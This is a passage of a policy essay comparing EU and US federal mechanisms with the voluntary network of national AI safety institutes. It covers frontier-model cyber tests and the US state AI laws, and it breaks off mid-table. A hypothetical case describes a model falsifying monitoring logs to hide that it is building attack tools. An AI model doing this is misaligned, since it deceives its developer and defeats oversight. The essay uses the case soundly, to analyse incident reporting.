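# Lessons from federal systems for coordinating national AI safety institutes

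## The Network of AI safety institutes and why federal systems are a useful comparison

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm and how well its safeguards work. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon set up their own. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through a voluntary group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network).

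Frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, come from a few companies and reach users in many countries. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, governments agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Several institutes may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model or from the same test, and nothing obliges them to agree.

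Federal systems have much longer experience of coordinating members that read the same rule or the same evidence differently. Their members keep their own authorities but share some binding law. The fifty US states have their own regulators and courts alongside the federal ones, and the EU, which is federal only in a loose sense, relies on 27 national administrations to apply common European rules. Both have built procedures for handling such differences. Some of these procedures might serve the Network, but others depend on features it lacks.

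### What an institute does

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that illustrates the work of a safety institute. Its staff had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network (or cyber range) for AI models to attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the builders modelled the likely threats, had the security design reviewed and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find a route that nobody had planted. AISI set three OpenAI models to work without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost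 about $50 in computing.

An evaluation is a structured test like this one, either of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. Zero Energy measured only what the models could do. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the versions the public uses. An outside tester normally needs the developer's help to get a commercial model in that state, so the test presumably depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

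Evaluations are the core of an AI safety institute's work, but institutes do other things too. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) sorts the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes into research, standards and cooperation. Research includes designing and running evaluations and more basic work on making AI safer. On standards, the American and Japanese institutes write voluntary guidelines, while the EU's AI Office sets standards that feed into regulation. Cooperation means bringing governments, companies and scientists together. In practice the categories overlap. AISI's staff wrote Inspect, an open-source software framework for running evaluations, and this research tool has become close to a common standard without a vote because several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it.

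The institutes differ considerably in size. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the American one's at $10 million for 2024/25. Governments gave none of the first institutes regulatory powers. The EU AI Office is the exception in the Network, since it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models. Its powers come from EU law, though, and other Network members cannot use them.

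Most institutes therefore see unreleased models only because developers let them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need new legislation to get it. AISI lost its early access for 17 days in September 2026 because of a White House request for first review. Testing in the United States is voluntary too. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not made it public by the following month, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Araujo and colleagues note that critics also worry that closeness to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality. An institute that needs a company's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to be careful in how it reports on the current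 one.

### The Network's history, members and powers

Governments laid the groundwork for the network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. The statement contains no legally enforceable commitments. The signatories expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and listed steps that their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, or building evaluations together "where appropriate". They also undertook to try to promote interoperability, meaning that one country's technical methods should work with another's.

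Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and were potential members, but in September 2024 the US government named Kenya as the last member for the time being, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In their mission statement, the members of what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as technical organisations, and TIME quoted their declared purpose, "to be a forum". At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video) and the findings of a first joint test.

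The ten members have not changed since. Two are in North America (the United States and Canada), three in Europe (the United Kingdom, France and the EU itself) and one in Africa (Kenya); the other four are Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. The EU takes part through its AI Office and France through its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), while the other 26 EU countries have no seat of their own. This matters little while members only hold discussions, but if the Network began to take votes, they would have to decide whether France should in effect be represented twice.

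By late 2025 the word "safety" was disappearing from official names in the field. The UK's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and the US had replaced its own AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network replaced the name "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" with its present one. The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time, a role that the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement. The role gave the UK no authority over the other members.

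In February 2026 the members published lists of points they agreed on and questions they had left open, and announced that they would meet again at the India AI Impact Summit. In July they met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, to mark the completion of their first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They plan to work next on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

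The Network works by consent and has no binding votes, no court and no power over developers. The February list illustrates how it handles disagreement. Participants at San Diego discussed whether outside evaluators should report their results on a common template but could not agree on how flexible it should be. They had no procedure for forcing an answer, so they left the question open, as the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records.

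The American commitment to the Network appears selective, which the rules of a voluntary body allow. The United States sat out the last of three published joint tests, in July 2025, but CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting five months later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical survey of AI governance, describes the Network's coordinating function as "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. The record supports a milder conclusion, since Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later exercise from which anyone could have withdrawn.

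### Three federal comparisons

The three comparisons that follow come from different corners of public law.

Many EU laws leave the technical detail to the European Commission, the EU's executive. In a procedure called comitology, committees of member-state representatives vote on the Commission's draft implementing rules. Votes on the more important rules are by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A government that loses the vote must still apply the rule.

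The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a single EU privacy law that national authorities enforce in parallel. When a company operates in several countries, one lead authority handles the case, normally that of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The lead authority shows its draft decision to the others. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all of them sit, can settle the dispute. These procedures make up the consistency mechanism.

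In the United States, the Constitution puts federal law above conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all, which is called preemption. Congress can instead set a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, a national standard that they may not exceed.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two institutes can disagree about a model in at least four ways, and a procedure that settles one kind of disagreement may not help with another.

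They may differ over how to run the test. Much depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small and weakly defended company. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, The Decoder reported. AISI gave it a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising when the budget ran out. An institute with a tenth of that budget would probably have described a weaker model, even though both institutes would have reported honestly.

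People can agree on the numbers in a result and still disagree about what they mean. Zero Energy is an example. AISI's staff took it to show a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. Thesis9 stressed that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error had given the model a head start, so the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. Both readings are fair, and an institute could base a worrying or a reassuring summary on either. Repeating the same test would not bring the two readings closer, but a new test with defenders on duty and the error corrected might.

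Two governments may also disagree about when to act, even if their institutes accept the April result and agree on what it means. One may think three takeovers in ten attempts are reason enough to ask the developer for stronger safeguards before release. The other may prefer to wait until a model succeeds nearly every time, or until it takes over a well-defended network. More testing will not resolve this, because the governments differ about how much risk to accept and who should bear the burden of caution.

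The last kind concerns mandate or national interest. When the Network published its points of agreement in February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the group and that its participation aimed to promote practices that reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Other members have been less blunt but also have their own priorities. British ministers have shifted AISI's focus from general AI safety towards national security, while Kenyan researchers, as Adan and colleagues describe, brought tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation to the 2025 joint test. An institute may have no objection to another's evaluation but no mandate to assign staff to it.

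Real disputes will often mix these kinds of disagreement. A government that dislikes a finding for commercial reasons has a strong incentive to attack the method instead, because that objection is more respectable. If the network took the attack at face value, it would commission a better test, and the government would still object.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Members of a federal system share binding law. When national authorities disagree over the GDPR, they are interpreting a text they must all apply. The Network's members share only statements of intent and best-practice guidance, so an institute that departs from them breaks no rule. France and the EU are a partial exception, because EU law binds France whatever the Network does. If INESIA and the EU AI Office disagreed about a duty under the AI Act, they could use EU legal mechanisms that neither could use in a dispute with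 CAISI.

Federal members also have a court above them, the Court of Justice of the European Union in one case and the US Supreme Court in the other. The court affects even disputes that never reach it, because officials who know that a judge may decide the matter have a reason to settle close to how they expect the judge to rule. From outside, this can look like patient consensus-building. Copying the meetings and deadlines without the court may not produce the same result, because the side that is happy with deadlock can simply wait.

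Federal members cannot easily leave. The US Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that a state has no right to secede on its own. An EU country may leave, but the United Kingdom, the only member state to have done so, took more than three and a half years from its referendum to its departure. The difficulty of leaving helps make majority voting manageable for those who run it. An outvoted government complies, if reluctantly, because it expects to win other votes and the alternative is drastic. In the Network, an outvoted institute could skip the next exercise and keep its seat, as the United States did in 2025. But easy exit also lets governments try things that they would never accept in a treaty, and the United States would probably not have stayed in a Network that could outvote it.

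Given these differences, the test for any mechanism the Network might borrow is whether it would still work without shared law or a court, and with members free to leave. A binding majority vote fails because the outvoted institutes would have no duty to comply, nobody could order them to, and they could leave. A rule that an institute must give written reasons when it rejects another institute's finding does better, because the reasons are useful to everyone who reads them, even if no court ever does. But it passes only in part, since no one could compel a reluctant institute to write them. Many federal mechanisms will probably also pass only in part, because they combine persuasion, which would still work in the Network, with compulsion, which would not.

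## Choosing which rules must be uniform, with the US fight over state AI laws

A network that tried to make every rule uniform would probably agree on very little, so its members must first decide which matters need a common rule. The United States has argued over that choice for most of its history and is now doing so for AI. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies whose models the institutes test, and Congress has yet to decide whether to replace the three laws, build on them or leave them alone.

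### How federal law displaces state law

The most direct method is express preemption, in which Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services, a precedent that the law firm Baker Botts cites in its analysis of the AI dispute. Such clauses can be broader than they first appear. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the airline clause stopped states from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements.

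Field preemption does not require an express clause in a federal statute. Courts can infer that Congress meant to leave the states no room because federal regulation is so thorough or the national interest so strong. In such a field, a state law is invalid even if it agrees with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it an offence to fail to carry federal immigration papers, although the same conduct was already a federal offence.

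Conflict preemption is narrower. A state law gives way only where nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or where it obstructs what Congress wanted. The Court found such an obstacle in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, so an injured driver could not argue under state law that her car should have had an airbag. The Court found no such obstacle in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), and a musician who lost an arm after a drug injection won her state claim. Federal officials had approved the drug's label, but the Court treated that approval as a minimum because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without asking them.

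Courts can also strike down a state law when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this a limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats all businesses alike still fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The Court rejected their challenge, partly because they conceded that the ban treated Californian and outside farms alike. A developer that challenged California's frontier law would have the same problem, since several of the largest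 AI companies are based in California and the law hardly favours local firms.

### Floors, ceilings and the California car waiver

If Congress acts, it has to choose between a floor and a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more.

A minimum standard makes sense only where people can tell which of two rules is stricter. A $15 minimum wage is stricter than a $10 one, but driving on the left is neither stricter nor laxer than driving on the right. A state that switched sides alone would gain nothing and cause accidents. Rules like this need to be uniform, though it often matters little which rule is chosen.

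For car emissions, Congress chose something in between. In 1967 it barred states from setting their own standards for new vehicles, except any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966. Only California qualified. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the ban for California if the state determines that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA may refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards are inconsistent with the Act's requirements, such as giving manufacturers enough time. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only by copying them exactly. Manufacturers therefore face at most two sets of rules nationwide.

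This arrangement has worked reasonably well for testing emissions controls. A National Research Council committee reviewed it in 2006 and recommended, in *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, that California keep its pioneering role because the rest of the country had later used controls first tested there.

The weakness of the Clean Air Act's waiver system is that California needs federal consent to set its own vehicle emission standards. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009. It withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In December 2024 it approved a rule under which zero-emission vehicles would make up 35% of new car sales in model year 2026 and 100% by 2035.

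Congress cancelled that waiver, and two others for trucks, in 2025. It used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute that lets simple majorities in both houses overturn a recent agency rule, without the 60 votes that most Senate legislation needs. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that a waiver is not a "rule" under that act, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed, but the majority went ahead. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day.

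The states argue that the waivers are not rules, so Congress could not use a procedure for rules to cancel them. The obvious reply is that both houses passed the resolutions and the president signed them, as with any law, and that the 1996 statute limits what courts may review. The case matters beyond these three waivers because the statute also forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form without new legislation. A future EPA might therefore lack the power to restore the waivers.

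### The dispute over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republican lawmakers were trying again by November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). President Trump declared that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026).

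Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order could not displace any state law by itself. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department must identify a state law and refer it to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote within days that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which amounted to conceding that a statute is the secure way to preempt state laws.

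Colorado was the first state to come under pressure in court, though over a law that was not about frontier models. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of AI in areas such as lending, hiring and college admissions to guard against discriminatory results. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case later that month. The department claimed that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity. It did not argue that federal law preempted the Act.

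Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, based mainly on notices to consumers, on 14 May, before any court had decided whether that was right. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits alone don't explain the change, since Colorado's legislature had already postponed the original law after businesses complained. But a state has less reason to defend a law against the federal government if it already doubts that law.

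On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The draft described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This is a conflict preemption argument. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The *Wyeth* case suggests that the policy statement would carry little weight by itself. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the federal drug regulator's statement, in the introduction to a rule, that its approvals preempted state claims.

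In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate their use. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill turned the current floor "into a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

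On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 9 would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The rules in the three areas would be uniform, but states would share in enforcing them, because their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

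The word "new" was ambiguous, because a state law that repeated the federal duties exactly might impose nothing new and so survive. The state's agency could then interpret the same words differently from the federal agency. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which accompanied the July bill, stated more clearly that the clause was aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

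On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that turns this clause into "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep those more protective than the bill. She had not released the full text by 29 November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so the three state laws stand for now. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January, its sponsors will have to start again in a House that Democrats will control.

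### Three state laws and one incident

California legislated first, in September 2025, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled in significant part on the other two. All three laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and their main duties are the same. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents.

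| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework duty from 2028 |
| Incidents covered | Access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Closely follows California | Certain unauthorised access to weights; otherwise closely follows California |
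| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | State government, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Annual |

(Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)

A hypothetical case shows how the laws would work together. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, engineers at a large developer discover that a frontier model doing routine programming inside the company has been falsifying the logs that the monitoring software reads. It did this to hide that it was building tools for attacking computer networks. Nobody has been hurt.

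The company's lawyers must answer much the same questions for each state. The model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour. The difficult question is whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The lawyers decide that it does, so all three duties apply.

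Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72-hour reporting period in Illinois starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If that happens at nine on Monday, the company has until nine on Thursday to report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. New York's 72-hour deadline falls at about the same time, while the report to California's Office of Emergency Services is not due until 21 March. If the model had put someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, California and Illinois would each have required the company to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

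The company would thus send three reports to four offices, which is a fairly minor nuisance. The differences between deadlines do little harm, because the company can write one account by Thursday, the shortest deadline, and send it to everyone.

Differences between definitions are more troublesome. If thieves instead copied the weights and nobody was hurt, California's definition would not cover the theft, because it requires death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would cover any theft of a frontier model's weights. Illinois counts "certain unauthorized access", in the wording of Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If each government published a yearly total of incidents, the totals could differ for the same events. Reporting everything to everyone would protect the company from penalties, but the totals would be comparable only if the officials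 also agreed on what to count.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based. They therefore cover practically every major frontier developer in the world. Capitol News Illinois describes the result as a de facto national standard, and it arose without preemption.

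### The case for uniform rules and the case for variation

Supporters of uniform rules mainly argue that differing state rules are costly. Each of the fifty states can write its own, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist Trevor Wagener estimated in November 2025 that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

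About $561 billion of that figure is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, so only about $40 billion comes from anything else. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast notes. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in estimating what the three frontier laws cost. To estimate that, a developer would have to count the staff hours it spends complying with each of them and compare the total with what a single federal law would require.

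The cost argument is weakest for frontier rules, because the start-ups that the White House says preemption would help do not usually train models above 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring estimated that a handful of models exceeded that threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, smaller companies will eventually face these laws too, which will strengthen the case for a single rulebook.

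Conflicting duties would be a better reason for uniformity than cost. If one state required a developer to publish what another required it to keep secret, the developer could not obey both laws, however much it spent. The three frontier laws do not create this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds their core requirements substantially the same, and a developer can obey all of them at once. Conflicts could arise if more states pass laws with different approaches. CCIA gave a similar warning about Connecticut's SB 5, a broader AI law that Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026 despite the group's objections.

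The usual case for variation is that states can experiment. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That description doesn't fit frontier AI very well, because a state that writes a bad rule for frontier models imposes it on developers everywhere and, through them, on users in other states. The frontier laws show states learning from one another. California started with transparency and a 15-day deadline, New York shortened the deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois added outside audits. The FRONTIER Act has all three features, including the 72-hour deadline. But copying a rule doesn't show that it works. California's law has been in force for less than a year and the other two are not yet in force, so nobody can compare their effects.

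The other argument for variation is that stricter states still protect people if Congress passes a poor law or an agency fails to enforce a good one. A federal ceiling on state rules removes that protection. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department official in charge could narrow the law's coverage by raising the thresholds that decide which models and companies it applies to, but could not lower them. Widening coverage would have required a new statute, and states could not have filled the gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

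### Who decides that a state rule is more protective

Trahan's floor would keep this insurance, but someone would have to decide which state rules are "more protective" than the federal ones. This is easy in some cases. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the bill's 72-hour one and would presumably give way. Other cases would be harder. If a state required developers to publish their audit reports in full, where the bill allows them to black out security details, the public would learn more about the company, but so would anyone planning to attack it. If a state required incident reports within 12 hours, officials would hear sooner, but from engineers who might not yet know what had happened. The state and a developer could sincerely disagree about whether either rule was more protective.

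Federal law offers several ways to decide when a state law counts as "more stringent" than a federal one. Congress can leave the question to the courts, which means years of uncertainty while the cases proceed. It can define the term, as federal health privacy rules do by listing what qualifies, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. The car waiver uses a third method, in which California itself judges whether its standards, taken as a package, are at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA may overrule that judgement only if it is arbitrary. This gives the state the benefit of the doubt but still requires it to give reasons. The method might suit AI incident rules quite well, although the events of 2025 show that the federal government can withdraw the benefit.

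### Sorting the Network's matters

The Network has no power of preemption, so it can only publish a common rule and hope that its members adopt it. The state laws suggest that members might, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's law without anyone ordering them to. But the legislators who copied the definitions still chose their own deadlines, which suggests that the Network should concentrate on definitions.

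Rules need to be uniform when no version is stricter or laxer than another. Incident categories are the clearest example. If the UK's AISI files a model's deception of its developer under "loss of control" and Japan's institute files it under "misuse", neither is being more careful, and their combined figures will be meaningless. Report fields, such as the date the developer discovered the incident, should also mean the same thing everywhere.

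Model identifiers should be uniform too. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, so a result labelled only with that name could mislead an institute that had tested the public version. A common identifier would have to record the exact version, which safeguards were on and what tools the model had. None of this requires members to agree on how dangerous a model is, which should make it easier to accept.

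The EU will need some special treatment. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a voluntary network cannot change the Act's definition of a serious incident. The car waiver suggests using one common set of incident categories and allowing one alternative, the EU's, with a published table for converting between them. Other members could use either set but should not invent a third.

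A minimum suits matters where it is clear what counts as doing more. For example, members could agree that every published evaluation will state the number of attempts, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards, and any institute could add its full transcripts. To avoid the dispute over what "more protective" means, the Network should base its minimums on things people can count. Members could easily check a requirement of "at least ten attempts", but they would argue over "at least as rigorous as the common method", and nobody in the Network has the authority to settle that argument. Busy institutes may treat any minimum as the target, so the members would need to raise it as models improve.

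Release decisions should stay national, since a common rule would either hide the members' differences over acceptable risk or drive some members out. National decisions also preserve some of the insurance that state laws provide in the United States, because one cautious government can ask for stronger safeguards when the others do not. A developer may well apply those safeguards everywhere rather than maintain two versions.

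Tests in local languages should stay national for a different reason. Kenya's institute is better placed than AISI to know how a fraudster in Nairobi writes to a victim in Swahili or Sheng, the city's street slang, and a common set of prompts translated from English would probably miss it. The Network should ensure that Kenya's results have the same identifiers and fields as everyone else's, so that other institutes can use them.

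## Agreeing and updating common test methods, with the EU committee procedure

Governments that agree to share a rule still need a way to write it and keep it up to date. The EU's comitology committees vote on such rules about 2,000 times a year. The Network has begun to write common test methods without any voting procedure. It can study the EU committees to see how officials from different countries agree on technical texts, and what happens when they cannot.

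### Why laws leave technical detail until later

An EU law can require weedkillers to be safe, but it is a poor place to list the safe ones because the evidence changes, companies invent new chemicals, and amending the law often takes more than a year. Legislators therefore write the aims and main duties into the law and authorise the Commission to settle the detail later in implementing acts, which are as binding as the law. National governments use the committees to keep a check on how the Commission uses this power.

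An implementing act may specify what a law means but may not amend or supplement it, even in minor respects. The Court of Justice applied this principle, summarised in the European Commission's *Working of committees in 2023* (2024), when it ruled in 2023 on a challenge by the company behind OnlyFans to EU tax rules for online platforms. To let the Commission change minor parts of a law, legislators must give it a different power, to adopt delegated acts. No committee votes on those, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can veto them.

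### From draft to vote

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out the committee procedure. The Commission sends its draft to a committee with a representative from every member state, normally at least 14 days before the meeting. A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote. Much of the negotiation takes place before the vote, because any member may suggest changes and the chair may amend the draft until the committee gives its opinion. The chair must look for the solution with the widest possible support and tell the members how it dealt with their suggestions.

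In justified cases, the chair can consult the members in writing instead of holding a meeting. A member that neither objects nor abstains by the deadline counts as agreeing. Normally any member can stop the written procedure and insist on a meeting.

The underlying law determines which of two procedures applies. In the advisory procedure, the committee gives an opinion, by simple majority if it votes. The Commission must take "the utmost account" of that opinion but can still go ahead against it. The examination procedure is stricter and generally covers rules of general scope and decisions on matters such as health, safety, the environment, trade and tax. It requires a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the population. The committee needs the same majority to reject a draft as to approve one, so a vote can easily end with neither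 result, which EU officials call "no opinion".

| Result under the examination procedure | In the first committee | In the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Positive opinion (qualified majority in favour) | Commission must adopt the draft | Commission must adopt the draft |
| Negative opinion (qualified majority against) | Commission may not adopt it, but may amend it or appeal | Commission may not adopt it |
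| No opinion (neither majority) | Commission may adopt it, with exceptions | Commission may adopt it |

If the first committee gives "no opinion", the Commission may not adopt the draft if it concerns taxation, financial services or the protection of human, animal or plant health or safety, if the underlying law forbids adoption, or if a simple majority of the members, at least 14 states, opposes it. In these cases, the Commission can bring an amended version back to the same committee within two months or send the draft to the appeal committee within one month.

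The appeal committee consists of the same member states, usually represented by more senior people, and votes by the same rule. It has two months to give an opinion. If it also fails to reach one, the Commission may adopt the draft. The regulation's preamble adds a softer restraint for sensitive subjects such as food safety, where the Commission is to avoid, as far as possible, going against any "predominant position" in the appeal committee that opposes the measure.

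Some laws also let the Commission adopt urgent measures before consulting the committee. The Commission must submit these measures to the committee within 14 days, and they normally last six months at most. Under the examination procedure, the Commission must repeal them at once if the committee gives a negative opinion.

### The glyphosate votes of 2023

Glyphosate is one of the world's most widely used weedkillers, and critics point to evidence that it may cause cancer and harm biodiversity. The EU decides whether to approve the chemical, and each member state then authorises the products that contain it. The approval was due to expire in December 2022, before the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had finished its review, so the Commission proposed a one-year extension. The appeal committee could not agree on the proposal, as Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation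 of glyphosate for one year* reported, and the Commission extended the approval anyway.

EFSA then reported no critical areas of concern that would prevent renewal, and the Commission proposed to renew the approval for ten years. On 13 October 2023 the standing committee on plants, animals, food and feed voted on the proposal, but there was no qualified majority for or against it. Germany and France were among the states that abstained, according to ARC2020's *Commission to Renew Glyphosate for 10 years*. Because the proposal concerned health, the Commission could not adopt it at that point and sent it to the appeal committee.

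The appeal committee voted on 16 November on exactly the same text, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) names five states that abstained and three that voted against. The table lists them with their approximate shares of the EU's population in 2023 and assumes that every other state voted in favour, which may overstate support.

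| Position | Member states and population shares | States | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
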